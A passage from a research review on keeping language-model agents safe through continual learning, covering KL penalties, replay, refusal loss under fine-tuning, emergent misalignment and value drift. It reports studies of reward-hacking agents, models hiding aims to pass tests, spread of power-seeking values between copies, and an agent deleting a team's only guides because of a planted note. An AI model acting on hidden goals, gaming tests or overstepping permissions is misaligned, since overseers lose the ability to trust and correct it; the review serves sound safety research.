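| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, programming | None | 23.8% | 80.8% | – |
| | Standard | 60.5% | 69.8% | 9.1 |
| | With replay | 59.6% | 77.9% | 6.6 |

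Standard training made the models more accurate on a single try but left them unable to solve some problems that the starting model could occasionally solve. Replay prevented most of that loss.

On mathematics, both KL coefficients reduced attained gain and still left more unrecovered loss than replay. Neither matched replay's final accuracy, either with one try or with 64. On programming, the starting models could solve more than four-fifths of the problems within 64 tries, and the stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply reduced what the models gained. The penalty also did not reliably prevent training from collapsing at high learning rates, whereas training with replay remained stable.

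The programming result is the closer parallel to safety training, because an approved model already has the refusals that its developer wants to keep. A fixed reference suits that purpose if the comparison includes prompts that call for refusal. Replaying successful answers would not protect refusals unless the developer also stored examples of refusals. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights and did not measure refusals.

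### Resetting the reference

Developers sometimes replace the reference at intervals during long reinforcement learning runs. Shen and colleagues cite ProRL, a method by Mingjie Liu and colleagues that periodically refreshes the reference policy and clears the training algorithm's running averages. Right after a refresh, the penalty is zero, so the model can move away from its new reference as freely as it first moved away from the old one.

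The formula for the optimal policy shows how much a reset can undo. Training to the optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If that policy becomes the next reference and the reward stays the same, another round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds,

πₙ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(n · r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the first reference. This is the policy that a single round with a coefficient of β/n would produce. Resetting the reference n − 1 times therefore has the same effect as dividing the strength of the original penalty by n.

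In the earlier example of a coding agent that cheats once in a thousand attempts, a β of 0.5 held cheating at 0.7%. Resetting the reference after each round raises the rate to 5% in the second round, 29% in the third, 75% in the fourth and 96% in the fifth. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the rate would rise more slowly, but it would still rise as long as the reward favours cheating.

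A developer could allow a reset only when the new reference passes the same safety tests as the old one. The protection then depends on the tests and on which earlier score the new score is compared with. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful requests, and the refusal rate starts at 99% and falls by 0.3 percentage points between resets. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so comparing each version with the previous one would probably miss the decline. After ten resets the rate is 96%, and comparing it with the first version's score would show the decline clearly. The developer can therefore let the reference for training move while keeping a fixed reference for testing.

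### What agents that learn in use are anchored to

Recent systems for training agents during use tend to rely on moving references. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that records a deployed agent's interactions, trains on them in the background and loads the new weights while the agent keeps working. The service stores each interaction with a reward and reuses it for a limited number of updates. Like *DAPO*, it limits changes in probability only relative to the version of the model that produced the interaction.

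The version used for comparison is always recent, because the system discards interactions after at most 25 updates with two of the algorithms tested and 50 with the third. Keeping interactions for more than 25 updates destabilized training with REINFORCE++, one of the first two.

Fallah and colleagues tested the service on Qwen3-8B, which had to obey complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Before training, Qwen3-8B followed the rules in 27.2% of cases. After 100 scenarios, the rate was 43.9% with REINFORCE++, 49.0% with PPO and 75.2% with SDPO, a method that also learns from written feedback. On earlier groups of scenarios, the final model scored between 4 and 8 points below its previous best. This drop measures forgetting within one stream of similar tasks, and the published results include no test of the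 released model's other abilities.

Some methods use the learning model itself as the reference. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher is the same model with an expert's demonstration added to its prompt, and the model learns to match the teacher's answers without seeing the demonstration. This keeps the training data on-policy and helps preserve earlier skills. But because the teacher shares the learner's weights, any drift in those weights also changes the teacher.

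The service does retain one fixed point, because it trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged. A developer who finds that the agent has drifted can remove the adapter and recover the released model exactly, but this discards everything the agent has learned since release. The unchanged weights do not limit drift while the adapter is in use, because even a small adapter can alter the model's behaviour considerably. However, keeping a fixed reference takes few extra resources, since the same server can run the released model with the adapter switched off.

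## Tests on the safety training of language models

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a language model's refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. They later attributed this fragility to safety training mostly changing the first few tokens of a response, which further training can easily change back. Researchers measure the damage by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on code completion, German news summaries and science questions, one after another. Its attack success rate rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5% across the six possible orders.

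Several groups have since treated safe behaviour as the old task and tested penalties and replay on it.

### Refusals as the old task

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) started with LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights and no safety training. They taught it to refuse 5,000 harmful requests and to answer 5,000 harmless ones that look harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging whether film reviews are positive, or Python programming. A second language model judged LLaMA2-7B's responses to three sets of harmful requests.

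Their version of Learning without Forgetting compares hidden states instead of output probabilities, which makes it closer to Jung and colleagues' feature penalty than to Li and Hoiem's method. It penalizes the squared change, on the user's own data, in the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token. Dark Experience Replay stores harmful requests and the safety-trained model's outputs, with one stored request for every 20 new examples. A-GEM also stores safety examples and removes the part of each training step that would increase the loss on them.

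| Method | Mathematics: attacks | Mathematics: solved | Reviews: attacks | Reviews: correct | Programming: attacks | Programming: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting (hidden states) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
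| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Elastic weight consolidation had the worst results of the four protective methods. On mathematics, most of the damage remained. On programming, it prevented most of the damage but cut the share of solved problems by more than half. A penalty too weak for one task and too strong for the other would produce this pattern. The Fisher values may also have contributed, since they tend to be very small for behaviour as firmly learned as these refusals.

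The hidden-state penalty did much better, even though it was computed on the user's mathematics data, which contained no harmful requests. It prevented nearly all the damage but lowered the mathematics score by 4.4 percentage points. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, a penalty computed on mathematics questions did not protect refusals at all. One likely reason for the difference is that a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and few changes to the weights leave all of them the same.

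### When the new data contains harmful examples

Alssum and colleagues next replaced part of the user's data with harmful requests and responses that complied with them. The table shows attack success after training on mathematics.

| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting (hidden states) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
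| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

The figures for Learning without Forgetting need checking. Its attack rates on the three tasks are 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3% with both clean data and 10% harmful data, while the rates for ordinary fine-tuning, A-GEM and Dark Experience Replay all rose with the harmful data. Its scores on mathematics and film reviews are also identical in the two conditions. Separate training runs are unlikely to match this closely, so one table may repeat the other's results. Another table in the paper gives 2.8% for clean mathematics. If the repeated figures come from the clean runs, the method may already fail when 10% of the data is harmful.

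The distillation penalty clearly failed when 20% of the data was harmful. On the harmful examples, it holds the model near its old refusals while the training labels reward compliance. Alssum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difficulty of distillation when the new data differ greatly from the reference model's training data. Dark Experience Replay faces the same harmful labels, but it also trains on stored requests, where no label contradicts the recorded refusals. When 10% of the data was harmful, A-GEM had attack rates between 6.8% and 16.6%, worse than on clean data.

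The protected models also refused some harmless requests. With 10% harmful data, the model trained with Dark Experience Replay refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, depending on the task. The rate was 1.4% to 3.0% with Learning without Forgetting and about 1% with ordinary fine-tuning, after which the model refused very few requests of any kind. The comparison does not include the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how often it already refused such harmless requests.

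A few stored examples were enough to keep attack success low. In the mathematics test with 10% harmful data, cutting the memory from 250 requests to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Stored examples helped much less on Tiny ImageNet, where 200 images preserved little. Refusals of plain harmful requests are much more alike than photographs from 200 classes.

The ranking also held on two other models trained on mathematics. With Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 83.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 12.5% with Learning without Forgetting and 7.1% with Dark Experience Replay. Learning without Forgetting lowered the share of problems solved from 49.8% to 36.6%, while Dark Experience Replay lowered it only to 48.2%. With the two-billion-parameter Gemma, the attack success rates were 78.8%, 11.1% and 4.0%, in the same order.

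### Matching the old model or training on good answers

A developer can use stored safety examples to train a model to match the reference model's recorded outputs on them, or to train it on written responses that show what it should do. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested each use separately and both together on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models that already had their developers' instruction training.

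The memory contained 350 harmful requests with written refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. It included only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered. During each of three tasks, the model trained on all 500 alongside 5,000 new examples. The table gives averages over three task orders. Unnecessary refusals are refusals of requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous.

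| Training | Mistral: attacks | Mistral: unnecessary refusals | Llama: attacks | Llama: unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Matching recorded outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Training on written responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

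Matching the recorded outputs kept each model close to its original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Training on written refusals made Mistral much safer than the original, but also made it refuse five times as many harmless requests. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's refusals rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with written responses but were 4.5% with recorded outputs.

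A penalty toward a reference model is therefore a good choice only if the reference already behaves as the developer wants. Otherwise, the developer has to correct the reference before anchoring later versions to it, or supply better answers during training and check for excessive refusals. The mix of stored examples gives some control over those refusals. In the two orders tested, when the share of harmless examples stored for Mistral was 50% instead of 30%, its unnecessary refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, but its attack rate rose by 1 to 6 points.

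None of this was visible in scores on the new tasks. Mistral's code-completion score, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every kind of training. A developer who monitored only those scores would not know whether the model answered 1% or 70% of harmful requests.

The order of the tasks also mattered. Training on science questions raised Llama's attack rate to 10.4% when that task came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% after sequences that ended with it. A safety test of one update in isolation can therefore underestimate its effect on a model that has already had other updates.

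Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured how training changed the models' internal activations. Earlier research had found that refusal often depends on a single direction in these activations, which researchers estimate by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. In Mistral, the cosine similarity between the directions before and after training, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.72 after training on written responses. Because the two models had moved almost equally far by this measure, a limit on this drift would treat them alike, even though one answered about 70% of harmful requests and the other answered 1%.

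Limits on weight changes were not a dependable alternative. SafeLoRA adjusts the weight changes made by fine-tuning, guided by the difference between a model's weights before and after its original safety training. It lowered Llama's average attack rate from 38.3% to 20.3%, but at the same setting Mistral's rate was 72.4%, slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. A stricter setting helped Mistral in the one order tested.

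### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond its refusals. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a provider could prevent emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on flawed answers from a single area, either code, law, medicine or security. A casual reader might miss the flaws. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment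 and above 50 for coherence.

The KL penalty compares the model with its original version on the flawed training examples. A second method penalizes changes in the activations at every fifth layer. The other two methods in the table add ordinary safe conversations equal to 5% of the training data. One selects them at random, and the other uses a procedure described below. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions.

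| Training | Code | Law | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Feature penalty | 3.6% | 26.8% | 20.2% | 24.4% |
| Random safe examples | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Selected safe examples | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The KL penalty prevented more than nine-tenths of the misalignment in every area. As with the hidden-state penalty in *Unforgotten Safety*, a comparison on the new data protected behaviour on very different inputs. Here, though, much of the protection came from learning less. Kaczér and colleagues also measured how often the model gave flawed answers in the area it had trained on, as a test of whether it could still learn a narrow behaviour that its developers might object to but a customer might want. Varying the strength of the penalty for the legal data gave these results:

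| λ | Misaligned general answers | Misaligned legal answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

At a strength of 0.1, which the main comparison used, the penalty removed most of the general misalignment and more than half of the legal misalignment. At 0.3 it removed nearly all of both. No setting stopped the misalignment from spreading while leaving the narrow behaviour intact. For the legal data at 0.1, the main table gives 2.2% and this table gives 3.0%, so differences of a percentage point between methods mean little.

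The feature penalty had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1. It did not reduce misaligned answers within the training areas either, so it hardly restrained the model. A stronger version might have worked, as the hidden-state penalty did for refusals.

### What the penalty kept the model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise in which symbols change meaning, to find tasks that a KL penalty prevents a model from learning. If + and × swap places, for example, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 becomes (4 × 2) + (4 ÷ 2) − 2, which equals 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of such problems, depending on which symbols had changed. With the penalty, it solved at most 1%, no better than before training. On arithmetic with the normal symbols, it scored 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

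The original model gives the ordinary answer a probability close to 1, so the penalty for learning any other answer is large, even when the new answer is harmless. The same penalty could make it hard for a deployed agent to adapt when a company redefines a familiar term or a software update reverses the meaning of a command.

Unfamiliar material does not always cause this problem. Before training, the model could not answer any questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It answered 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the penalty. Repeated runs of ordinary fine-tuning varied by only about 0.7 points, so the penalty's 3-point gain is probably not due to chance, though the penalized model was trained only once. The model had no firm answers about the Faroese texts for training to contradict, whereas the arithmetic exercise contradicts answers it gave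 with high confidence.

The penalty also slowed reinforcement learning. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% on school mathematics with GRPO and no penalty. With the penalty, it reached 87.7% at β = 0.1 and 78.3% at β = 0.3, and at β = 1 it finished at 61.3%, below its starting point. These are averages of three runs. Alternating the reinforcement learning with training on safe conversations did not reduce accuracy, which reached 91.3% with 5% safe data and 93.7% with 20%. The experiment measured only learning, so it does not show whether either method prevents misalignment in reinforcement learning.

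### Choosing safe examples

The selected examples in the comparison came from a large collection of harmless conversations. Kaczér and colleagues looked for answers that an aligned model finds likely and a misaligned one finds unlikely. For each answer, they calculated the average loss per token, L, under the aligned model and under several models that they had deliberately misaligned. The score is

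s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L_misaligned is averaged over the misaligned models and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. Leaving ε aside, an answer with a loss of 0.5 under the aligned model and 0.8 under the misaligned ones scores 0.6. The misaligned models came from the other three areas, so the method did not need to know in advance what was wrong with the new data.

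Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals. Training on them made the model give more incoherent answers to general questions, so the researchers filtered them out. The remaining examples prevented an average of 94% of the misalignment, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour almost completely. It was also still able to learn the redefined arithmetic symbols.

With Qwen2.5-32B, the advantage of selected examples over the KL penalty was less clear. After medical training, misaligned answers fell from 35.4% to 2.5% with the penalty and to 7.9% with 5% selected examples. The penalty also did better on code and security, but slightly worse on law. Raising the share of selected examples to 50% brought misalignment below 0.5% in all four areas, but this adds 50% more data to every training run.

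The value of added examples depends on what they contain. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to preserve its general alignment with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these into the training data slightly worsened that alignment. Giving them more weight helped but interfered with learning the medical task. A KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the same examples, gave one of the two best trade-offs among the methods tested.

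Kaczér and colleagues had succeeded with nearly the same number of random safe examples, about 270. The variety of those examples probably explains part of the difference, since Azarbal and colleagues got better results from mixing when they used a more diverse set. The two groups also set different standards. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100, while Azarbal and colleagues set the threshold at 80 and so counted much milder lapses.

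A second experiment by Azarbal and colleagues shows how narrow the protection can be. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions about greatest common divisors. In the training data, some users asked the assistant to confirm an answer they had proposed, and these answers were always right. The model became better at mathematics but also began to agree with users who were wrong, including about capital cities and medicine. Examples of the assistant correcting mistakes about divisors could prevent this on divisor questions, but examples from more distant subjects could not. The results varied widely across six runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

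In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq and colleagues (2026) report a similar need for relevant examples. Training Mistral-7B and a Qwen model of the same size to stop refusing requests on one subject also weakened their safety on others. Adding a small set of examples from the affected subjects largely restored their safety.

### After the penalty is lifted

A penalty may only postpone emergent misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a KL penalty suppresses it, but that very little further training without the penalty lets the bad behaviour spread beyond its original subject. In Soligo and colleagues' explanation, becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming harmful in one area only, and the result is more stable. The penalty keeps the harm to one area, and ordinary training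 then moves the model to the general harm that is easier to learn.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a learning-rate schedule that would lead to the narrow solution without a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different schedules, but none produced clearly better general alignment at the same training loss.

These results mean that the developer of an agent that keeps learning cannot apply a penalty to one risky update and then drop it. A company that releases a model's weights has even less control, because whoever trains the model next can leave the penalty out.

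Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of emergent misalignment is forgetting. If fine-tuning merely erased a model's safety training, its answers should resemble those of the pretrained model from before that training. On sets of 320 and 1,414 questions, the misaligned models tended to do worst where the pretrained model also did badly, but the correlation averaged only about 0.3, and the overall scores usually differed. Forgetting can therefore explain only part of the change. The rest depends on what the model learns from the flawed data, and a KL penalty resists both the forgetting and this new learning.

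### Learning one set of preferences after another

The harder case for an agent is a series of updates that are each meant to improve its values. In *LifeAlign*, presented at the AAAI conference, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of human preferences in turn: following instructions, writing like a person, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness.

All the methods used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Its loss compares each response's probability under the model being trained with its probability under a reference model, so it includes a form of reference anchoring, but only on the current preferences. The table shows the scores out of 100 that another language model gave the responses. The first column is calculated from the published final scores and average changes.

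| Method | Just after learning each task | At the end | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 47.4 | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 56.0 | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay | 54.7 | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 56.3 | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All tasks together | – | 57.0 | – |

Elastic weight consolidation did not reduce forgetting on this measure. Its final score was higher than that of ordinary training only because the model had initially learned each task better. With replay, the model forgot less but still lost almost seven points.

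LifeAlign combines replay with a restriction on weight changes. During training, its loss downweights pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so that repeated training on them does not change the model more than necessary. After each task, the method discards the smallest components of the matrix of weight changes as noise. It then halves the part of the remaining change that lies along directions in which earlier tasks also changed the weights, and keeps the rest in full.

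The weight restriction accounted for most of the gain. In a separate comparison, the average change on earlier tasks was −7.0 with replay alone, −4.5 with replay and the new loss, and almost zero with replay and the weight restriction. A limit on weights can evidently work well when it depends on the direction of the change and the model is also trained on old examples.

### How far the results can be compared

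| Study | Behaviour measured | Model sizes (billions of weights) | New training | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | Answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones | 2 and 7 | One task | One result per setting |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | The same | 7, 8 and 9 | Three tasks in turn | Three to six orders, with three runs of one order |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Harmful answers to open questions | 3, 7 and 32 | One task | Mostly one, three for reinforcement learning |
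| Azarbal and colleagues | Alignment of general answers, agreement with false statements | 2 and 8 | One task | Six in the divisor experiment |
| Li and colleagues | Quality of responses to six kinds of preference test | 7 and 8 | Six tasks in turn | One result per setting, three orders for some methods |

The large effects are probably reliable despite the small number of runs. In the repeated runs by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the standard deviation of attack rates was at most 2.5 points, far less than the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and either kind of replay. Small differences between good methods are less reliable, especially where a study reports a single run.

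The high score of *LifeAlign* is weak evidence about refusals. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's responses and reference answers, as well as the judge's scores, and a model can do well on both without refusing every dangerous request. A low attack success rate also does not show that a model is honest or gives sound advice.

Measurements of emergent misalignment can also depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), training on a few good examples at first appeared to realign a misaligned model almost immediately and protect it from further bad training. Most of this effect came from a difference in response length between the two datasets. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. Studies that protect a model by adding safe examples need to rule out differences in response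 length as an explanation.

All five studies in the table used fixed sets of questions, and language models judged most of the answers. The harmful requests were mostly direct. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that their results do not show that a model would resist people who adapt their prompts to it or attack it over several turns, as some users of a deployed agent would.

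## From keeping old skills to keeping values

The case for anchoring an agent's values rests on an analogy with skills. A model's weights hold both, so new training can overwrite both, and penalties against changing the weights should protect values as they protect skills. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) raises a similar idea, drawing on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web. Experience easily changes beliefs at the edge, while logic and fundamental values near the centre rarely change. Chan asks whether developers could reuse elastic weight consolidation or replay to keep a model's central beliefs fixed while the rest of it learns.

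There is good evidence that training can overwrite values, at least for the behaviour that safety training produces. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing separates the weights that make a model safe from those that make it capable. Besides the experiments on refusals, Chan cites a case in which training OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b on a small collection of web text turned it back into something like a base model, which merely continues text.

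Penalties and replay have also protected some refusal behaviour in tests. However, a value is a reason for acting rather than an action such as a refusal. Ngo's *Value systematization* defines values as what an agent considers desirable for its own sake, as opposed to strategies, which matter only as means. Extending these methods from refusals to values raises problems that did not arise in tests on image classifiers.

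### Value change without forgetting

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of forum posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, describes three ways an agent's values could change after release, none of which requires the agent to forget anything.

One risk is uncontrolled generalization. Developers choose the training data before release and can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but after release the agent learns from whatever its job provides. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the series, Subramani and colleagues compare this to how work changes people, such as someone paid by the billable hour who may become less honest about time, or a salesperson who may become better at manipulation. As a possible remedy, they suggest a little training on the agent's intended character before each daily update, which amounts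 to using replay to preserve values.

The case for an output penalty is strongest for preserving values, because the penalty grows with any change in the compared outputs, whatever the cause. Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment even though forgetting explains only part of it. The objection that value change is not forgetting is therefore weaker against output penalties than against methods that only rehearse old skills, since an agent can keep every old skill and still acquire a new aim.

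The next route is value systematization, Ngo's term for when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's main human example is utilitarianism. Some people start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which explains many of those intuitions but overrides others. An AI that values both obedience and human morality might come to value what people would want under ideal conditions. An AI that values emotional connection with people, or appearing trustworthy, might come to value influence over them.

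Subramani and colleagues expect such reflection when an agent finds that helpfulness and honesty conflict, meets a situation where nobody has clear preferences, or changes its view of what the world contains. Someone who stops believing in consciousness, for instance, has to reconsider what it means to care about conscious welfare. Developers may also ask for reflection. An agent that keeps learning retains its conclusions, whereas a chatbot without memory loses them when the conversation ends.

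Researchers disagree about how often this would happen. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another post in the series, gives two counterarguments: agents may reflect only on strategies, and good initial training may keep their values from changing much even if they reflect on those values. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small informal survey of AI safety researchers, eight of nine respondents expected learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents to transform the economy.

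Weight penalties look particularly weak against systematization. Ngo argues that distance between weights is probably a poor measure of how well an agent has kept its values, because a small change in weights could preserve most goals but alter which ones serve the others. French raised the same difficulty for skills in describing "weight cliffs".

In the last route, values spread between copies of a model that share a memory or weight updates. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that some values are especially likely to spread. A copy that aims for long-term influence has a motive to pass that aim on to later copies, while a copy that aims only to finish its task does not. A rare aim could then become common. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. A commenter on the piece expects selection among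 text memories to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, and thinks use after release is very unlikely to produce power-seeking values if training has not.

The three routes could also combine. An agent might pick up a bad aim in one kind of task, generalize it through reflection and then pass it on through shared memory.

### Bounded and unbounded updates

Subramani and colleagues consider all these risks much more severe when updates are unbounded, meaning the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested. They also distinguish updates that people can read, such as text notes, from unreadable ones, such as most changes to weights. When updates are bounded and readable, a developer can look for changed goals and delete the memories that caused them.

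Reference anchoring is one way to bound weight updates. It limits value change only if the chosen measure of distance from the reference model grows when values change, and a limit on each update still allows drift over many updates. Anchoring may also prevent some of the learning that developers want most. Subramani and colleagues cite the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI able to invent whole new fields without human help would have to keep changing its weights. They think bounded, readable updates may suffice for most office jobs. For the hardest research, companies might run agents with unbounded updates internally and release tested snapshots of them.

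### Values have no complete test set

A researcher can test whether a network still recognizes flowers by showing it flowers. Honesty is harder to test because it matters most when a lie would be useful and go unnoticed. Ngo compares an AI whose values change only in a new situation to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election. Comparisons made during the campaign would not have revealed the change.

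A random sample can miss a situation simply because it is rare. A sample of 10,000 situations will probably miss one that occurs once in every 100,000, but an agent that handles a million situations a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

A developer may not need to sample every situation. If one general disposition produces many kinds of behaviour, protecting a few examples could protect the rest. Fifty stored requests were enough to keep most of LLaMA2-7B's refusals, and emergent misalignment suggests that different behaviours can shift together. But when Azarbal and colleagues tried to keep a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, examples from distant subjects did not help. A developer would therefore have to measure how far protection spreads for each value, and would need examples of the distant situations to do so.

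Memory makes those examples harder to produce, because an agent may act on months of accumulated notes, each written in response to earlier ones. Subramani and colleagues doubt that evaluators could build a realistic substitute for these notes before release. Retesting the agent during use takes more resources, and Chan warns that a model that learns from its tests may overfit to them.

Two kinds of test do not need a list of correct answers. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that an irrelevant change to the input leaves the behaviour the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, even after the laws change. An agent with consistently bad values would pass, because this tests only consistency. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes testing stability under reflection. A researcher asks the model to revise a list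 of principles, then gives the revised list to a fresh copy. This repeats until the copies stop making changes. The result would give some evidence of where reflection leads, which comparing present outputs cannot provide.

### The same outputs from different motives

An output penalty compares what two models do, but different motives can produce the same action. Ngo describes an AI that at first values good behaviour for its own sake. After its values shift, it behaves well only because doing so serves another goal. Its outputs might not change until it has an opportunity to act on that goal. Until they do, a penalty for departing from the earlier version's outputs would stay near zero, however high its coefficient.

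If the approved reference model already hides its aims, it passed its tests by behaving well in them, and a penalty for departing from it preserves that good behaviour along with whatever produces it. The penalty makes the bad behaviour harder to train away if the comparison with the reference includes the rare situation in which the model would act on its aims, and does nothing about that situation otherwise.

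Ngo also describes value concretization, a process that narrows an agent's values and might help. A hidden goal that rarely affects an agent's actions may add complexity without increasing reward, so further training might remove it and leave the agent motivated directly by the good behaviour. The type of penalty could affect whether this happens. A plain L2 penalty holds every weight near its old value, including those behind the hidden goal. Elastic weight consolidation would leave those weights freer, because weights that hardly affect the outputs have low Fisher values. No experiment has tested either prediction.

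The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looking inside the model after each update to check whether the mechanisms behind refusal have survived, which could reveal damage before behaviour changes. It adds that current methods mostly describe a fixed model, and that researchers lack mature ways to follow a mechanism through training. The activation measurements by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show the difficulty, since the direction linked to refusal had moved about equally far in a safe model and an unsafe one.

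Matching the reference model's outputs is still useful. If the agent keeps behaving well in every situation it meets, its users are safe whatever its motives. But confidence that it will behave well in new situations depends on why it behaved well in the old ones.

### Change carried by text memory

Many agents write notes in one session and read them in the next. The notes can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights.

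Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a harmful goal could spread this way, using 20 scenarios and 11 leading models. In each scenario, one agent's instructions gave it a harmful goal that it could not carry out in that session. In one, the agent came to see a folder as a security risk but had no permission to delete files. It wrote a note about the folder. A later agent, which had ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and permission to delete files, read the note and deleted the folder, which held a team's only copy of its operating guides.

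A later agent carried out the harmful goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated it explicitly, and in 18% when they described only what that agent cared about. Goals could also survive 100 sessions of unrelated work. The researchers supplied the harmful goals, so the experiment shows how well memory can carry such goals but doesn't measure how often agents would develop them.

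An agent's memory can also cause less dramatic changes. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), memories of a user's biased preferences made every tested model use its tools worse, while neutral memories had little effect. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's written self-description from careful to quick and decisive, and let it store memories of users who rewarded speed. Its answers' decisiveness, as rated by a second model, rose from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original self-description, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift had persisted through the memory. The experiment used five tasks and models from one family, so the exact fraction means little.

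An output penalty measures different things depending on whether the reference model is also given the agent's memory. Suppose an agent refuses a doubtful request with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.5 after reading a note in its memory that claims such requests are usually legitimate.

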